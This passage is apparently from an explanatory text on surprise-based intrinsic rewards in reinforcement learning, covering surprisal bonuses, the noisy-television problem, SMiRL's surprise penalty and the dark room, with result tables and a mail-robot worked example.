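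False alarms also limit how often an agent can ask for help. If a detector goes off by mistake on 1% of steps, a robot that takes 1,000 steps an hour would stop about ten times an hour, and the people in charge would soon ignore the detector or switch it off. The robot could make fewer calls if it started with less disruptive responses, such as slowing down, taking another reading or trying the door again, and called someone only if the oddity continued. This would take one extra trip for the east door, but for the rattle the robot would have to finish checking before the wheel came off.

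## Does rewarding or penalising surprise solve the problem?

The reward can also depend on surprise. An agent that earns extra reward for unexpected events will look for them, while one that loses reward for them will try to keep its surroundings predictable. Both respond to surprise without an alarm, so this approach might seem to give a model-free learner the sensitivity to surprise that it lacks.

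The usual formula, as Hou, An and Du (2025) give it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, is

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

Here $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward from the environment, $r^i_t$ is the intrinsic reward the agent generates for itself, and $\beta$ weights the intrinsic reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the total.

An intrinsic reward based on how unexpected the next state was requires a prediction of that state. In *VASE*, Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019) add a model to the ordinary model-free loop. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, then turns the mismatch into a reward. They call such an agent model-based, but its policy doesn't use the model to plan. The agent resembles the model-free policies with a separate predictor, except that the predictor's output goes into the reward instead of an alarm. In their simplest test, an agent had to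 find the only reward on a flat square. One agent took 26,663 steps with a surprise bonus, and another took 2,059,459 without one.

### A bonus for surprise

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alternated between training a model on stored transitions and updating a policy with a model-free policy-gradient method. Ideally, the bonus would be the divergence between the true transition probabilities $P$ and the model's probabilities $P_\phi$, which vanishes once the model is right. The agent doesn't know $P$, however. The divergence equals the expected surprisal minus the entropy of $P$, so they left out the entropy and used the surprisal alone:

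$$r' = r - \eta \ln P_\phi(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus.

One study tested a surprisal bonus on five simulated control tasks in which the agent received no reward until it had done something difficult. Without a bonus, the median score was zero on all five. The surprisal bonus gave good results on all of them, although in one task, driving a car up a hill, a bonus from a model that never learned anything was also enough.

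### The noisy television

The problem with leaving out the entropy is that the agent keeps receiving a bonus for unpredictable events even after the model has learned the true probabilities. The average surprisal then equals the entropy, which stays above zero wherever outcomes are random.

Suppose the mail room has a television, and each press of a button shows one of 100 channels at random. As with the hundred-sided die, every press has a surprisal of 4.6 nats even under a perfect model, however often the robot has pressed the button. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on surprisal, pressing the button forever is worth 4.6/(1 − 0.9), or 46, while delivering the post is worth 9. The robot will leave the television only if the weight is below about 0.2.

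This is the noisy television problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction errors as rewards in 1991. Achiam and Sastry knew of it but argued that an agent would usually find the real rewards before its model became good enough for noise to dominate the bonus.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test that put a television in a maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The same slowdown can happen in a world that isn't random, because a poor model or a partial view can make predictable events look like noise.

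The distraction can also be mild. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze added a random number to the agent's observations. One agent used PPO with a bonus called random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards states where the copy is poor, so it mainly measures novelty. This agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that received its goal as an input. The noise lowered the PPO agent's success rate by about 11% and the other agent's by about 8%.

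### Rewarding progress, disagreement or new surprises

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The television's channels are no more predictable after a thousand presses than after a hundred, so the agent would stop getting rewarded for changing them. Achiam and Sastry tried a version of this, but in the car task the model learned so quickly that the bonus dropped to zero too early.

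Hou and colleagues, who still consider the problem open, train a second network to predict how large the error of the previous version of the model would be. The bonus is

$$r^i_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $g$ is the predicted old error for the current observation and action, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. They compared this bonus with others in a simulated car whose possible positions and speeds they divided into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent could choose to freeze the car and receive random readings. The table gives the average share of bins that agents visited over five runs.

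| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, using only features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least, although its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between runs. The last method ignores noise the agent cannot influence, but here the agent could switch the noise on.

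A bonus for disagreement between models works because predictors trained on the same noise all settle on its average and stop disagreeing. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) refines this bonus by subtracting what the agent would already have learned from the earlier steps of an imagined route. In three grid-world tasks with a noisy television, this method and an older disagreement-based one kept succeeding, while the success rates of the methods without an ensemble of models fell almost to zero.

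Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, reward the agent only for new kinds of surprise. They represent each surprise as a list of numbers, the difference between the prediction and the observation, and store recent surprises in a memory that they clear after each episode. An autoencoder tries to reconstruct the latest surprise using this memory, and the bonus is the reconstruction error. If the agent has often had the same kind of surprise, the autoencoder reconstructs it accurately and the bonus is small, even if the surprise is large.

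Le and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent looked for a red box and could watch white noise at any time. Adding the surprise memory to RND raised the agent's score by about 25%, to 0.9. An agent with no bonus scored 0.85. The memory weakened the attraction of the noise, but the noise still earned larger bonuses than anything else in the maze, including the box. In another task, where the agent had to cross a room with lava, the average return was 0.78 without a bonus, 0.25 with RND and 0.71 with RND and the memory. They explain that the surprise bonus drew agents towards the lava.

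These changes improve exploration but make the bonus worse at detecting unexpected events. Disagreement between the models depends only on their predictions, so if they all expect the east door to lead to the corridor, the bonus is close to zero even when the robot arrives in the courtyard.

A bonus for learning progress would penalise the agent for the surprise. If the logarithm of the error at the door is normally −4 and rises to −1 on the unusual arrival, the bonus is −4 − (−1) = −3. A surprise memory would reward the first rattle of a loose wheel, but the reward would shrink as the rattle continued, even though the wheel would be no safer.

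### A penalty for surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, argue that the real world already supplies plenty of unexpected events, and that keeping life predictable takes skill. Their agent's reward is

$$r_t = \ln p_\theta(s_t)$$

where $p_\theta$ is a density model, an estimate of how common each state has been so far in the current episode. In Tetris, for example, the model can track how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, it contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 when it is empty and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when it is full. The policy receives the model's parameters as an input, because the reward for a state changes as the episode goes on.

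SMiRL's "surprise" does not depend on the previous state or action, so it is closer to novelty within one episode. The mail robot would get the same reward for entering the courtyard through either door.

Berseth and colleagues trained the agent without any task reward. In Tetris, where pieces pile up unless the player clears them, it learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas humanoids trained to seek novelty jumped off both.

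Avoiding surprise in the long run can require accepting some at first. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the trained agent searched for doors that moved between episodes, because they led to a quiet room. It learned this only with an extra bonus for exploration. Combining the SMiRL reward with a task reward also helped a humanoid learn to walk faster and with fewer falls.

### The dark room

These environments become disordered if the agent does nothing. In a static environment, an agent can avoid surprise by staying where it is. This is known as the dark room problem. A mail robot rewarded only for avoiding surprise would never leave the mail room. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL may find trivial solutions in static environments.

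The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues replied that living things come with expectations about their own condition, so an animal starving in a dark room would be in a very surprising state. Designers can give SMiRL similar expectations by starting its density model with examples of desirable states, but this in effect specifies a goal. Berseth and colleagues used this method to make SMiRL copy patterns in Tetris.

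Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise at the start of each episode. Their measure of surprise is again based on a density model. A simple bandit algorithm makes the choice, using the feedback

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

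where $H$ is the entropy of the states in the last episode and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the entropy that a random agent produces. If the random agent's entropy is 100, and seeking surprise raises it to 130 while avoiding surprise lowers it only to 95, the feedback is 0.30 for seeking and 0.05 for avoiding. The agent therefore learns to seek surprise, because that is where it has more influence.

The agent chose to seek surprise in a still maze, where it found the exit, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived. On a large map with randomly moving butterflies, it avoided surprise and caught more than half of them, since each catch removes a source of disorder. On a small map, it sought surprise and avoided the butterflies, although even a random agent caught most of them. The agent did about as well as one trained on the task reward in a simplified version of Freeway, but control over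 entropy was largely unrelated to the score in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix.

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) try to replace the choice between rewarding and penalising surprise with a single reward called PRIME. It rewards the agent for what it can still learn about a transition and subtracts a penalty for randomness that no learning can remove. The agent should explore until it has nothing left to learn, then prefer predictable outcomes. They tested PRIME on small versions of the butterfly and maze tasks, with 15 runs of each method. Maze scores are the best success rates over any 20 consecutive episodes.

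| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

PRIME worked in both tasks, but so did RND, which has no special mechanism for choosing a direction. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen to 0.04, and the other intrinsic methods had declined too. An agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to visit the exit. Furutanpey and Dustdar have not yet compared PRIME with Hugessen and colleagues' agent. They also meant to use disagreement between five value networks to measure what remained to be learned, but the disagreement was close to zero, so the bonus came almost entirely from counts of past visits.

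### What happens to surprise inside the reward

Suppose the mail robot gets a surprisal bonus with a weight of 1, and its model assigns a 98% probability to the corridor and 1% to each of two other rooms. The table shows the reward prediction error for the east door, which has a Q-value of 9, with the bonus added.

| Event | Extrinsic reward | Bonus | Value of next room | Reward prediction error |
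|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, as usual | 0 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Courtyard | 0 | 4.6 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Corridor, with an unexpected payment of 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 10 | 4.6 |
| An unexpected room worth 4.9 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.02 |

With the bonus, the courtyard now produces an error, so the learner responds to an event it used to miss. With a learning rate of 0.5, the door's value rises from 9 to 11.3, and the robot will favour that door in future. A penalty of the same size would lower the value to 6.7 and send the robot to the west door instead.

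But the value learner still receives only one number, so it cannot distinguish the odd arrival from an ordinary one with a reward of 4.6. The bonus can also hide an event that plain Q-learning would have registered. Without the bonus, the room worth 4.9 would have given an error of −4.6, but the bonus cancels the loss, so the error looks like that of a normal trip. A different weight on the bonus would cancel the errors from different events.

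Rescaling the bonus can also hide lasting changes. Achiam and Sastry adjusted $\eta$ at every round of training to keep the average bonus roughly constant. If a change in the world doubled the average surprisal from 5 to 10 nats, $\eta$ would halve and the average bonus would stay the same.

The bonus also has no effect on a frozen policy. SMiRL is a partial exception because its policy receives the density model's parameters as an input. Even after training, the policy can act differently depending on which states have been common in the episode.

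The information is easy to keep, because the predictive model calculates the surprisal before it is added to the reward. A designer can also send the surprisal to an alarm, or use it to adjust the learning rate, as SurNoR does while using novelty as the reward. The alarm and the bonus can use different measures. For example, the mail robot could get a bonus for learning progress, which the television would soon stop producing, while an alarm monitored the raw surprisal at the east door.
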